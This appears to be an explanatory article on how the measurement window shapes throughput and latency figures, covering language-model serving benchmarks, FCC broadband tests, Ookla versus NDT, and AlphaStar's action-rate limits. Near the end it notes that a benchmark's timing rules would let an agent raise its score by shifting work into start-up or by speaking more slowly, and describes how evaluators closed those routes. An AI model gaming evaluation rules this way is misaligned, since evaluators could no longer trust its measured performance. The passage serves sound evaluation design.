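# Choosing the time window when measuring the throughput of AI systems, and its effect on capability and safety results

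## Throughput, latency and the measurement window

Throughput is the amount of work a system delivers divided by the time over which someone counts that work. Engineers quote it for factories, roads, computer networks and AI systems, in units such as cars per hour or answers per second. Latency is the delay between a request and its result, or the first part of its result. A system can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a lorry full of backup tapes can move a large amount of data per day, but the recipient gets none of it until the lorry arrives. A throughput figure depends on the measurement window, which is the period, with a defined start and end, over which the tester counts the work.

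In an AI evaluation, evaluators give a system tasks under fixed conditions and score what it does, to learn either what it can do or how often it fails in some harmful way. The system is often an agent, which is a language model running inside software (the harness) that gives it tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and lets it take many steps without a person directing each one. Many evaluations involve time. Evaluators may report the system's speed, stop it after a set time such as an hour, or count failures over a set period, so that "no successful attacks" means none in that many hours of trying. In each case, someone chooses when the measurement starts and ends, and the result depends on that choice.

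### Four choices in one fraction

Write N(t0, t1) for the work that a system delivers between time t0 and time t1. Then

throughput = N(t0, t1) / (t1 − t0)

Throughput can't be calculated until the tester has chosen the unit of work, when the measurement window starts and ends, and whether to count time spent waiting.

For language models, the usual unit is the token, a short piece of text that is often a whole word or part of one. Gaikwad (2026), in *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving*, an internet working document that is not a standard, equates 20 tokens a second with roughly 900 English words a minute, which makes a token about three quarters of a word. Models split text differently, so the amount of text in a token varies between them. Testers also disagree on what to count. *Shift Parallelism* (2025) adds the tokens of the user's prompt to those of the response,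 while *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* (2025) counts whole requests. This choice can change the throughput figure greatly. Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems*, report that in a 2024 record of real coding requests on Microsoft's Azure cloud, the median prompt had 1,928 tokens and the median answer had 8. If a request of that size took 2 seconds, its throughput would be 0.5 requests a second, 4 output tokens a second, or 968 tokens a second with the prompt included.

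Time to first token is how long a language model takes to return the first piece of its output after a request, but papers start the clock at different points. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving* (2026) starts it when the test software sends the request, so the measurement includes any time in a queue as well as the time the model needs to process the prompt. *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, starts it when the serving system accepts the request, so the measurement excludes any earlier network delay. Some services hide the reasoning that a model produces before it answers, so *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* records a separate time to first visible token.

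A tester can end the measurement window when the last output arrives or at a fixed time. Suppose ten requests start together, nine finish within 10 seconds and the last takes 20. Throughput is 0.9 requests per second over a 10-second window and 0.5 over a 20-second window. A request that never finishes has no end time, so testers also need a rule for counting failures. *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests commercial AI services, assigns a speed of 0 to any request that fails on the provider's side.

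Throughput measurements differ in which waiting times they include. *Meta-Metrics and Best Practices for System-Level Inference Performance Benchmarking* (2025) calculates throughput as tokens produced divided by generation time, excluding the time to first token. Artificial Analysis includes the time to first token but excludes the time an agent's tools take to run between requests.

Wikipedia's article on network performance states that the choice of time window "will often dominate calculations of throughput". It cites no source, so the statement cannot serve as evidence, but one can check it with a little algebra.

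### A start-up delay and a steady rate

Take a system that delivers nothing for a start-up delay L and then works at a steady rate r. Open a window of length T at the moment of the request, with T longer than L. The system works for T − L of that time and delivers r(T − L) units of work. Dividing by T gives

rate from the request = r(T − L) / T = r(1 − L/T)

If the window instead opens at the first output, the same work is divided by T − L, and the measured rate is r. The rate over the longer window is r multiplied by 1 − L/T, the share of that window in which the system was producing output.

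If a language model waits 2 seconds and then writes 50 tokens a second, a 500-token answer takes 2 + 10 = 12 seconds and a 50-token answer takes 2 + 1 = 3 seconds.

| Length of answer | Time from request to end | Rate from first output | Rate from the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 3 s | 50 tokens/s | 16.7 tokens/s |
| 100 tokens | 4 s | 50 tokens/s | 25 tokens/s |
| 500 tokens | 12 s | 50 tokens/s | 41.7 tokens/s |
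| 5,000 tokens | 102 s | 50 tokens/s | 49.0 tokens/s |

Both columns are correct. The constant 50 describes capacity, which is how fast the system produces tokens once it has started. This number is useful to an operator planning how many machines to buy, because a server that handles many requests at once can write for one user while another waits, so the 2-second delay need not reduce its total output. The other column describes the speed a user experiences. Someone who used the capacity figure to predict the wait for a 50-token answer would expect 1 second but wait 3.

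The choice of window changes the result by a factor of three for the 50-token answer and by 2 percent for the 5,000-token answer. The effect depends on the size of L relative to T. In this example, the two figures come within 5 percent of each other once the window reaches 40 seconds, or 1,900 tokens. Whether the "often" in Wikipedia's sentence is right therefore depends on how common short windows are. The three public records of real traffic that Agrawal and colleagues tabulate provide some evidence. Their median answers are 8, 30 and 41 tokens, well within the range where the wait determines the result. Those records are a couple of years old, and models that reason at length write far more per request, so the share of short answers may be smaller today.

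Changing the window can also reverse a ranking. A rival to the model above might wait only half a second but write 40 tokens a second. Measured from first output, the original model is faster, at 50 tokens a second to the rival's 40. Measured from the request, the rival is faster on a 50-token answer, at 28.6 to 16.7, but slower on a 500-token answer, at 38.5 to 41.7. They tie at 300 tokens, where both need 8 seconds. A tester who knew this could choose the winner by choosing the length of the answers. If one system has both the shorter delay and the higher steady rate, it wins under either window at every length, and the choice of window affects only the margin.

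The formula is older than language models. PARKBENCH's *Multi Processor Low-Level Benchmarks*, a set of tests from the 1990s for computers with many processors, uses it for messages passed between processors. In terms of a message (or answer) of n units, it reads

rate from the request = r / (1 + h/n), where h = rL

Here h is the length at which the user gets half the steady rate. For the model in the table it is 50 × 2 = 100 tokens, as the second row confirms. PARKBENCH reports four numbers for each machine to show different aspects of performance, but only two of them are independent. Anyone who has L and r can compute the rate for any window, whereas a single rate reported without its window cannot be converted to the rate for another.

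Token rates can mislead whether they are measured from the request or from the first token. Agrawal and colleagues consider two requests that both wait 10 seconds and then receive a token every 20 milliseconds. Dividing the total time by the number of tokens gives 1.02 seconds per token for an answer of 10 tokens and 0.03 for an answer of 1,000, even though both users waited equally long for the first token. In one of their comparisons, a widely used serving system kept 60 percent of requests waiting more than 25 seconds, but a plot of time per token barely showed the delay. The average rate after the first token can also hide delays, since a smooth stream and a stream with long stalls can have the same average.

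If the measurement window opens when the first token arrives, the time spent producing that token falls outside the window. *Beneath the Tokens* (2026) therefore divides N − 1 tokens, not N, by the time from first output to the end. Using N overstates the rate by 0.2 percent for a 500-token answer and by 14 percent for an 8-token answer.

Artificial Analysis has used both windows. An earlier definition on its *LLM Performance Leaderboard* measured output speed from the arrival of the first chunk of the answer. On 3 November 2026 the company redefined output speed to cover the whole request, from sending it to receiving the final token. This fits the aim stated in its *Benchmarking Methodology*, which is to represent what customers experience rather than the most the hardware can do. With 500-token answers, the new definition would have lowered the output speed of the model in the table from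 50 to 41.7 tokens a second with no change in the service. The company also changed its workloads, token counts and averaging period that day, so comparing the published figures from before and after doesn't isolate the effect of the window.

### Warm-up, steady state and goodput

The derivation assumed that the rate is constant after the delay. Real systems usually have a warm-up, an initial period before they reach their normal rate. They then enter a steady state, in which the rate no longer drifts, until the work begins to run out. Gaikwad lists several causes of warm-up in a model server: the software is still compiling parts of itself, stores of reusable results are empty, and the server has not yet gathered enough requests to process them in efficient groups. If a server writes 400 tokens a second in its first minute and 1,000 thereafter, its average throughput from the start is 700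 tokens a second over a two-minute window and 940 over a ten-minute window.

Measurements from the first few minutes can also overstate a system's throughput. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) calls these "honeymoon numbers". A model server stores intermediate results for the text it has processed. Once they fill the available memory, the server has to set aside half-finished requests to make room, which slows it down. A server that manages 1,200 tokens a second for five minutes and 900 after that will average 1,200 in a five-minute test and 925 in an hour-long one. Broadband speed tests have the same problem when a line starts fast and then slows down.

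The standard remedy is to measure in the steady state. Gaikwad requires testers to exclude warm-up or report it separately. The IETF, the internet's standards body, likewise defines the achievable throughput of an internet connection as the data it carries per unit of time in equilibrium. This seems right for measuring capacity, but it is wrong for a user whose provider shuts down idle servers and restarts them on demand, because that user has to wait through the warm-up every time. Steadiness also depends on the time scale. Jain points out in *End-to-end Estimation of the Available Bandwidth Variation Range* that the spare capacity of a network path varies significantly between time scales. Earlier work ignored this and estimated only an average.

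Goodput is throughput that counts only useful work. In networking, it excludes the bits used for addressing and for resending lost data. For language models, *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* defines it as the requests per second that a service completes within required limits, for instance on the time to first token. Gaikwad calculates it by multiplying throughput by the share of requests that meet the limits. A server that completes 10 requests a second with 60 percent on time has a goodput of 6, which is lower than the 7.6 of a server that completes 8 with 95 percent on time. The measure exists because operators can raise throughput by making users wait longer. Agrawal and colleagues note that gains reported for earlier serving systems often failed to appear in practice because they required delays that users would not accept. For agents, Gaikwad defines "agentic goodput"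 as the share of tasks that an agent completes successfully within stated objectives, which makes it a proportion rather than a rate.

### Windows that deflate a result

A measurement window can deflate a result as easily as inflate it, though most of the suspicion about windows concerns inflated figures. Suppose an agent spends 20 minutes reading an unfamiliar program and then fixes one fault every 10 minutes. Its steady rate is 6 faults an hour. Over two hours from the start it fixes 10, or 5 an hour. If evaluators stop it after 30 minutes, it has fixed one, or 2 an hour, and if they stop it after 15 minutes, it scores zero. The formula from the table applies here, with L equal to 20 minutes. Evaluators would be wrong to conclude from the zero that the agent cannot fix faults in this program, because the score results from their time limit.

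In a safety test, too short a window makes a system look safer than it is. An attacker who needs five hours to prepare will have no successes in a four-hour test, so the defence will appear perfect. Counting idle time can also mislead. If an agent fails four times in 100 hours of operation, its failure rate is 4 per 100 hours. If the evaluators also count 900 hours in which the agent sat idle and could not have failed, the reported rate drops to 0.4 per 100 hours.

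## Bursts and sustained rates in internet speed tests and game-playing programs

Some systems work faster at the start of a job than later, and others speed up unpredictably. The burst rate is the rate over a short favourable stretch, and the sustained rate is the rate the system can keep up. A single average mixes the two in proportions that depend on the length of the measurement window. US regulators faced this problem in 2011 when they measured home broadband.

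### Broadband lines with a fast start

Some American cable companies sold a feature called PowerBoost, which raised the speed of a download for its first few seconds. *Measuring Broadband America*, a 2011 study by the US telecommunications regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), gives the example of a customer who pays for 6 megabits per second (Mbps) and receives 18 Mbps for the first 10 megabytes.

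Ten megabytes is 80 megabits, so the boost lasts 80/18 = 4.4 seconds. In that time the line delivers 53.3 megabits more than it would have done at 6 Mbps. For a window that opens at the start and lasts T seconds, with T longer than 4.4,

average speed = 6 + 53.3/T Mbps

| Window | Average speed |
|---|---|
| First 2 seconds | 18 Mbps |
| First 5 seconds | 16.7 Mbps |
| First 10 seconds | 11.3 Mbps |
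| First 30 seconds | 7.8 Mbps |
| First 2 hours | 6.01 Mbps |
| From second 25 to second 30 | 6 Mbps |

Lengthening the window reduces the boost's effect on the average only slowly. A window that opens at the start has to last almost three minutes before its average comes within 5 percent of 6 Mbps, whereas five seconds is long enough to measure the rate correctly if the window opens after the boost has ended.

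The FCC therefore ran every test for a fixed 30 seconds and logged the average speed every five seconds. It reported the first five seconds as the burst speed and the last five as the sustained speed. It didn't know the exact settings of each company's boost, so it ran trials beforehand and found that the effect had disappeared after 20 seconds, five seconds before the last window began.

The published results cover 6,851 participants in March 2011. The FCC found no significant difference between burst and sustained download speeds in the evening peak on fibre or on DSL, which runs over telephone wires. Every cable plan with a speed boost exceeded its advertised speed in the first five seconds, and one service reached 152 percent. For uploads, Cox and Comcast averaged between 130 and over 200 percent of the advertised speed on some plans of 1 to 2 Mbps. Cable customers therefore needed to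 know whether a company was quoting its burst or sustained speed.

Which figure is more useful depends on the task. As the FCC points out, the boost helps with web browsing, which moves small amounts of data over short connections, but the burst speed is a poor guide to the speed of a long download. In the example above, the boost cuts the time to load a 1-megabyte page from 1.3 seconds to 0.4. It cuts the time to download a 1-gigabyte film only from 1,333 seconds to 1,324, because it saves at most 9 seconds on any transfer.

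*Measuring Internet Speed* (Feamster and Livingood, 2019) reports that boosts of this kind seem to have fallen out of use since, perhaps because ordinary lines became so much faster. The opposite problem, a slow start, is still common.

### Connections that start slowly

Most internet transfers use the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), a set of rules for exchanging data reliably. The sender doesn't know at first how much the path can carry, so it begins at a low rate and speeds up as the receiver acknowledges data, in a phase called slow start. Feamster and Livingood warn that a test that includes slow start and ends too soon will understate the line's capacity.

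Suppose a 100 Mbps line climbs steadily from zero to full speed over two seconds. By then it has carried as much data as a line that starts at full speed after a one-second delay, so its average over the first T seconds is 100(1 − 1/T) Mbps when T is at least 2. The average is 67 Mbps over 3 seconds, 90 over 10 and 97 over 30.

In both cases, two windows that open at the same moment give a reader enough to separate the start from the rest. If the average is A1 over the first T1 seconds and A2 over the first T2 seconds, then

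rate between T1 and T2 = (A2 × T2 − A1 × T1) / (T2 − T1)

The boosted line averages 16.7 Mbps over the first 5 seconds and 7.8 Mbps over the first 30, so its rate over the last 25 seconds is 6 Mbps. The same calculation gives 100 Mbps over the last 20 seconds for the line with the slow start, which averages 90 Mbps over the first 10 seconds and 96.7 Mbps over the first 30.

The two most widely used speed tests treat the start of a connection differently. MacMillan, Mangla and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Analysis of Ookla Speedtest and Measurement Labs Network Diagnostic Test*, compared them in a laboratory and in people's homes. The Network Diagnostic Test (NDT), run by Measurement Lab (M-Lab), opens one connection for about ten seconds and divides the total data transferred by the total time, including slow start. An older version of Ookla's Speedtest took 20 samples of the speed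 and discarded the two fastest and the slowest quarter, which in effect removed slow start. Ookla doesn't publish its current method, but the researchers could see from recorded traffic that it still discards low samples.

In the laboratory, the researchers connected two computers by a cable, so that they knew the true capacity, and then added artificial delay. With little delay, both tests measured about 95 percent of capacity on lines of up to 2,000 Mbps. On a 100 Mbps line, NDT's median result fell to 90 percent of capacity with a round trip of 100 milliseconds, 83 percent at 200 milliseconds and 31 percent at 500. Ookla still measured 87 percent at 500 milliseconds, 2.8 times NDT's figure. The paper's summary gives this gap as 56 percent, which is the difference between the two results as a share of the line's capacity.

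The sender has to wait for acknowledgements before it speeds up, so slow start lasts longer on a high-latency path and takes up more of NDT's fixed ten seconds.

The treatment of slow start explains only part of the gap. MacMillan and colleagues also calculated a plain average for each Ookla run. As delay increased, this average began to fall while the speed that Ookla reported stayed level, so discarding the low samples did raise the result. But the plain average still fell less than NDT's. The researchers attribute this to two other features of Ookla's test. It opens up to eight connections when delay is high, and its median duration rises from 3.5 seconds with no added delay to 15.7 seconds at 600 milliseconds. Dropping the first few seconds of an NDT run would therefore not reproduce Ookla's result.

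For the home study, the researchers wired a small computer to the router in each of 126 households in one large American city. Between November 2021 and August 2022, these computers ran the two tests back to back more than 80,000 times. In the median household, Ookla's result was up to 5 percent higher in 73.8 percent of the pairs, and 5 to 25 percent higher in another 13.4 percent. The average difference was statistically significant in 111 of 135 households (counting a household again if it changed its plan), but it was usually small.

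Long round trips would matter more in India and Brazil than in the United States. In April 2022, 4.7 percent of NDT tests in India and 11.5 percent in Brazil had a round trip of more than 200 milliseconds, compared with 1.5 percent in the United States. Ranking countries by their NDT results will therefore tend to understate the speed of Brazilian lines more often than that of American ones.

### What to measure first, and when to stop

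*Framework for TCP Throughput Testing* (Constantine, Forget and colleagues, 2011), an informational IETF document also known as RFC 6349, sets out a fuller procedure for business networks. Before measuring throughput, the tester finds the largest packet the path can carry whole, the round-trip time in quiet hours, and the capacity of the narrowest link. The tester should then run the throughput test for more than 30 seconds, excluding slow start, and repeat it at different times of day.

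The preliminary measurements reveal faults that a throughput test alone would miss, whatever its time window. Constantine and colleagues give the example of a receiver that accepts only 16 kilobytes, or 128,000 bits, before the sender must wait for an acknowledgement. If each round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the throughput is 128,000/0.005 = 25.6 Mbps, even though the path could carry 100 Mbps. An hour-long test would give the same result, and only a tester who already knew the path's capacity would see that the receiver was at fault.

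Long tests transfer a lot of data, though. *TURBOTEST* (Sagar, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that M-Lab's tests generated 12 petabytes of traffic in September 2024. To reduce the load, M-Lab now stops some tests once they have transferred 250 megabytes. This cap makes the measurement window shorter on faster lines. At full speed, a 1,000 Mbps line reaches 250 megabytes in 2 seconds, while a 100 Mbps line would need 20 seconds, so its test runs for the full ten seconds. Slow start takes up a larger share of the shorter window, so the capped test can understate the speed of fast lines.

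TurboTest decides separately for each test when to stop. Every half second, one model checks whether the test has gathered enough data. When it has, a second model estimates the result that the full ten seconds would have given. Sagar and colleagues tried it on about a million past NDT tests. One setting cut the data transferred by 91.7 percent, with a median error of 18.6 percent. The most cautious setting cut it by 85 percent, with a median error of 11.8 percent. If a line's speed varies too much for a reliable estimate, the system lets the test run to the end.

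An error of 12 percent is larger than most of the differences that MacMillan and colleagues found between Ookla and NDT, though it would be acceptable to someone who only needs to know whether a line delivers roughly 25 Mbps or 250. Sagar and colleagues also treat the full ten-second result as the correct speed. On a path with a long round trip, that result is too low, so an estimate that matched it exactly would be too low as well.

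### AlphaStar's actions per minute

A boost or a slow start comes at a known moment, so a tester can place the window around it, but a burst in a game can come at any time. In the video game StarCraft II, two players build armies and fight in real time. Players measure their speed in actions per minute (APM), and giving more commands lets a player steer soldiers one by one. In December 2018 AlphaStar, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat two professionals, Dario Wünsch (TLO) and Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa), by five games to none. Observers wanted to know whether AlphaStar had chosen better strategies or had simply acted faster than a person can.

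In January 2019, DeepMind's announcement *AlphaStar* (2019) reported averages of 277 actions per minute (APM) for AlphaStar, and 390 and 678 for the human players MaNa and TLO. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking. Five days later, it clarified that TLO's keyboard settings had inflated his figure by rapidly repeating commands, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions had sometimes exceeded those of both players.

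DeepMind had in fact limited AlphaStar's rate for these matches, over four window lengths at once.

| Window | Limit | Actions allowed in the window |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 600 APM | 50 |
| 15 seconds | 400 APM | 100 |
| 30 seconds | 320 APM | 160 |
| 60 seconds | 300 APM | 300 |

The longer windows stopped AlphaStar from acting at 600 APM for a whole minute, but no limit applied to periods shorter than five seconds. In principle, AlphaStar could have taken all 50 actions allowed in five seconds within a single second, a rate of 3,000 APM, and then waited for four seconds. It could also act less in quiet periods and then act at the full 600 APM when a fight began.

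Critics argued that this was roughly what happened. The best-known critique is by Aleksi Pietikäinen. According to the summary in *Did AlphaStar just click faster*, he wrote that AlphaStar exceeded 1,000 APM over five-second periods and 1,500 for fractions of a second, and that the fastest human cannot keep up more than 500 for longer than a second or two. He and DeepMind were probably counting different things, which would explain how his five-second figure could be above DeepMind's limit of 600. According to DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* post (October 2019), the game's own counter can record one of the program's actions as three.

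*The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) is an independent analysis based on recordings of the games. In the second game against the human player MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions per minute (APM) and MaNa averaged 270. Over their fastest five seconds, AlphaStar reached 495 APM and MaNa reached 615. Both comparisons suggest that AlphaStar was slower than MaNa.

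Korzekwa found that MaNa's peaks came early in the game, when he was switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving them new orders. AlphaStar's peaks came in battle, and most of its actions were precise commands to its army. Korzekwa therefore compared peaks in combat only. In 15 recorded games between professionals, the players' five-second combat peaks were mostly between 200 and 350 APM, and none was clearly above 450 once Korzekwa excluded repeated clicks and orders unrelated to the fight. AlphaStar exceeded 400 APM over five seconds of combat 14 times in its five games against MaNa, and its peak was close to 500 or higher in every game. Korzekwa concluded that this advantage was large enough to have substantially influenced the match.

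One reader of *Did AlphaStar just click faster* replied that AlphaStar had learned from human games and may have copied the human habit of making many needless clicks, in which case its raw rate overstates its real speed. That may be true of other parts of the games, but Korzekwa found no such clicks in the combat peaks. A better reply is that speed alone had never been enough. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues at DeepMind, *Nature*, 2019) notes that earlier programs took tens of thousands of actions a minute and still never beat a professional. AlphaStar clearly played better than those programs in other ways, but this doesn't show that it would have beaten MaNa at MaNa's speed. DeepMind's averages couldn't show that either.

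At DeepMind, Vinyals and colleagues allowed the next version at most 22 actions in any five seconds, not counting duplicates, down from 50. Oriol Vinyals, who led the project, said in Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft* that limits over longer windows also kept the average reasonable. The new version saw the game through a movable camera, as people do, and played on the public online service. Vinyals and colleagues compare its APM there with that of human players for each of the three sides, or races, a player can choose.

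| Race | Average, AlphaStar / humans | 99.9th percentile, AlphaStar / humans | Maximum, AlphaStar / humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 200 / 260 | 554 / 789 | 755 / 890 |
| Protoss | 205 / 234 | 537 / 907 | 621 / 1,814 |
| Zerg | 259 / 317 | 823 / 1,663 | 1,192 / 4,199 |

This is much better evidence than a pair of averages because it includes the peaks. But human peaks contain many wasted clicks, as MaNa's did, so a lower peak for AlphaStar doesn't prove that it was slower at the actions that mattered. The chart's caption also doesn't give the window over which the peaks were measured. The limit of 22 actions in five seconds is equivalent to 264 a minute, or at most 792 on the game's counter if each action counts three times. The Zerg maximum of 1,192 is higher, which could be because the limit ignores duplicate actions or because the peaks were measured over less than five seconds.

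Under these limits, AlphaStar was rated above 99.8 percent of ranked human players. TLO, who advised the team and co-authored the paper, wrote that the program's control no longer felt superhuman. The result doesn't settle the argument about the December matches, because this version was trained differently and most of its opponents were weaker than MaNa.

The limit also changed how the program played. In smaller experiments, Vinyals and colleagues found that both lowering and raising the limit made AlphaStar weaker. They suggest that a faster program spends its training on perfecting fights and explores fewer strategies. TLO similarly told Rock Paper Shotgun that a single perfectly executed attack would often end the game before the restrictions, and that play became more varied afterwards. Loosening a rate limit can therefore lower a program's score as well as raise it.

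### Choosing the window lengths

When a rate is uneven, a tester should report it over at least two window lengths, one that covers the whole job and one no longer than the shortest stretch that can decide the outcome. That stretch is a few seconds for a battle in StarCraft and less for a web page. A limit on a system's speed should also apply over at least two window lengths, because a limit over one window allows the system to exceed that rate over any shorter one.

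The tester should also state where the short window falls. For a broadband line, the first and last five seconds of a 30-second run are enough. For a game, the useful figure is the highest rate over any five seconds of combat. The highest rate over any five seconds of the whole game can give the opposite result, as it did for MaNa. If the rates over the short and long windows agree, as they did for fibre and DSL in 2011, one figure is enough.

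## Measuring the speed of a model service

A language-model service differs from a broadband line in two ways that affect the measurement. It handles many requests at once, so some are half finished when the measurement window opens and others when it closes. Its speed also depends on how many requests it is handling. To measure the rate that a service can keep up, a tester

1. warms it up with requests that don't count;
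2. checks that its rate has stopped drifting;
3. opens the window;
4. keeps sending requests at the planned load;
5. closes the window without stopping the load;
6. waits for every request that started in the window to finish.

Bhimani, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters*, followed most of these steps. They ran 17 versions of open language models on one or two desktop computers, with 1 to 64 requests in progress, and recorded 846 windows. Each window lasted at least 600 seconds. If fewer than 20 requests had started by then, they extended the window a minute at a time, up to 3,600 seconds. Only 30 windows needed extending, and the longest lasted 2,280 seconds.

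### Warm-up and drift

A warm-up that ends too early leaves slow start-up work inside the window. *Benchmarking Methodology for Large Language Model Serving* (Gaikwad, 2026), a companion to the terminology draft and also not a standard, requires a warm-up of at least 100 requests or 10,000 output tokens, whichever is greater. Bhimani and colleagues warmed up each service for at least 120 seconds and continued until every connection had completed a request. NVIDIA's testing tool AIPerf lets the tester set both a number of requests and a time, but it ends the warm-up when it reaches either one. With settings of 200 requests and 60 seconds, a service that completes 40 requests a second would get a warm-up of 5 seconds.

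Gaikwad also tells testers to let the queue empty after the warm-up. The measurement window then begins with the server idle, and the first requests all start together, so the counting rules below matter more.

To confirm the steady state, Gaikwad recommends sending probe requests until latency varies by less than 10 percent from one to the next. This detects a server that is still compiling its software, but it can miss a slow decline. If the rate falls by 1 percent per probe, every comparison stays within the 10 percent limit, yet the rate is 18 percent lower after 20 probes. Comparing the rates in the first and last few minutes of the window would reveal the decline.

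Phones lose speed in this way because they slow their processors as they heat up. In *LLM Inference at the Edge*, Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026) asked the same small model for the same essay 20 times in a row on four devices, with a one-second pause between runs.

| Device | Fastest run | Sustained rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 40.5 tokens/s | 23.7 tokens/s | −42% |
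| Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra | 12.2 tokens/s | 10.4 tokens/s | −15% |
| Laptop with an NVIDIA RTX 4050 | 138.9 tokens/s | 131.7 tokens/s | −5% |
| Raspberry Pi 5 with a Hailo-10H chip | 6.92 tokens/s | 6.91 tokens/s | 0% |

The iPhone's first two runs averaged 36.8 tokens a second and took about 45 seconds in all, so a one-minute test would mostly have measured a cool phone. After the fourth run, the rate stayed near 25 until about nine minutes into the test, when the phone grew hotter still and the rate dropped to 23.7. A two-minute warm-up followed by a five-minute window would have shown a steady rate, but the result would have been 5 percent too high. The Samsung's last run was its slowest, so it may still have been slowing down when the test ended.

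Discarding the laptop's first run raises its average, because that run included start-up work and reached only 93.8 tokens a second, but discarding the iPhone's first runs lowers its average. As with broadband boosts, both rates are useful, since someone who asks a phone an occasional question gets the cool rate and an agent that runs all day gets the hot one. Tummalapalli and colleagues tested one unit of each device with one prompt, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other phones. Heat seems to matter less in machines with fans. Bhimani and colleagues had a few unusually slow launches, but the slow machines were no hotter than the others.

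### The load and the test client

The test client is the program that sends the requests and records the replies. In a closed-loop test, it keeps a fixed number of requests in progress and sends a new one whenever one finishes. In an open-loop test, it sends requests on a schedule, whether or not the earlier ones have finished.

A closed-loop test can hide a stall. Suppose a service answers each request in 1 second but freezes for one minute during a ten-minute test. A closed-loop client with one request in progress records 539 requests of 1 second and one of 61 seconds. The average latency is 1.1 seconds, and more than 99 percent of requests take the usual 1 second. An open-loop client that sends a request every 2 seconds sends 300 in the same test. Sixty of them wait, the first for a full minute, because requests keep arriving during the freeze and the service then needs another minute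 to clear the queue. An open loop better represents a public service, whose users keep sending requests during a freeze. A closed loop suits a fixed group of users or agents who each wait for one answer before sending the next request.

The client can also be slower than the service it measures. Many clients run as a single process on one processor core. If tokens arrive faster than that core can record them, they queue inside the client, which wrongly counts the wait as part of the service's delay. In *Identifying and Mitigating Systemic Measurement Bias in Production LLM Inference Benchmarks*, Chandrasekar and Kramberger (2026) connected several clients to a simulator that replies almost instantly, so nearly all the recorded delay came from the client. They set each client to send 1,000 requests a second. vLLM Bench, which comes with a widely used model server, reached 146. The client of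 InferenceX, a public benchmark of AI hardware formerly called InferenceMAX, reached 443. The single-process clients added between 8 milliseconds and 58 seconds of delay. Chandrasekar and Kramberger's own tool, which divides the work among several processes, sent all 1,000 and added 0.63 milliseconds. They were promoting that tool, but the gap is too large for that alone to explain.

A longer window makes the error worse. If a client can record 10,000 tokens a second and the service sends 12,000, the backlog grows by 2,000 tokens every second. The client records a token 12 seconds late if it arrives after one minute, and 60 seconds late if it arrives after five. The measured throughput stays at 10,000 tokens a second, which looks like a steady state.

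Small services don't have this problem. Each simulated answer had 200 tokens, so even vLLM Bench recorded about 29,000 output tokens a second, while the fastest setup that Bhimani and colleagues measured generated 529. At higher loads, the tester should run the client against a simulator first, and check that it achieved its set request rate in the actual test.

### Which tokens to count

Suppose ten requests start together when the window opens. Each lasts 100 seconds and produces 50 tokens a second, and the client starts a new one when each ends. The window closes after 120 seconds, when the second group of ten has been running for 20 seconds.

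| Tokens counted | Number | Throughput over 120 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Those received in the window | 60,000 | 500 tokens/s |
| All those of requests that finished in the window | 50,000 | 417 tokens/s |
| All those of requests that started in the window | 100,000 | 833 tokens/s |

The service generated 500 tokens a second throughout, so the first count is correct. The second omits the 10,000 tokens already generated for the unfinished requests. The third includes 40,000 tokens generated after the window closed.

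At a constant rate, neither error can exceed the length of one request divided by the length of the window. With a 620-second window, the two wrong counts give 484 and 565 tokens a second, and with a 3,620-second window they give 497 and 511. The errors also vanish if the requests are staggered. If one starts every 10 seconds, 12 finish and 12 start in any 120 seconds, and all three rules give 500 tokens a second. Requests keep starting and finishing together when a test begins on an idle server and every answer has the same length. Bhimani and colleagues mixed answers of 128, 256 and 512 tokens, which prevents this, and counted tokens received in the window.

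For latency, they instead took every request that started in the window and followed it to its end, even if it finished after the window closed. Without this step, slow requests drop out of the results. Suppose half of all requests take 10 seconds and half take 100, so the true average is 55 seconds. A tester who counts only requests that start and finish within a 120-second window will include short ones if they start in the first 110 seconds, but long ones only if they start in the first 20. The measured average would be 24 seconds, or 51 with a 600-second window.

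The client has to keep sending new requests while these last ones finish. On one of Bhimani and colleagues' machines, the 16-bit version of the model Llama 3.1 8B took 521 milliseconds per token with 64 requests in progress and 72 milliseconds with one. If the client had stopped sending requests when the window closed, the remaining ones would have run up to seven times faster as the others finished, and the measured latency would have been too low.

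*RSIBench-Infra* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives AI agents eight hours to speed up the software that runs or trains a model, then times the result. To measure throughput for some text models, it replays a full list of requests, up to four at a time, and stops the clock when the last one finishes. For others, it counts every token received before a cutoff, including tokens from unfinished answers. For the largest model, Kimi K3, this window is one hour.

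A full replay includes the period at the end when fewer requests are running. If four requests at a time each produce 50 tokens a second for 1,000 seconds, and one then continues alone for another 100 seconds, the average throughput is 186 tokens a second instead of 200. Wu and colleagues therefore compared each result only with a baseline they timed under the same rule.

Their clock also excluded the time to start the service and load the model. This is reasonable for a service that runs for weeks, but it lets an agent improve its score by moving work into the start-up period. A change that makes the service 10 percent faster but adds 20 minutes to its start-up puts it ahead in total work done only after 220 minutes. In their speech task, Wu and colleagues prevented a model from raising its score by speaking more slowly. They divided the length of a fixed reference recording by the time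 taken, instead of using the length of the speech the model produced.

### Speed with and without the first token

If throughput is defined without the time to first token, as in *Meta-Metrics and Best Practices for System-Level Inference Performance Benchmarking*, testers can use short answers because the initial wait no longer lowers the measured rate. *Meta-Metrics* reports that cutting answers from 1,024 tokens to 128 made a set of Llama 3.1 8B tests 2.7 times more efficient and kept 96.6 percent of the accuracy. However, such short tests would miss a slowdown from heat.

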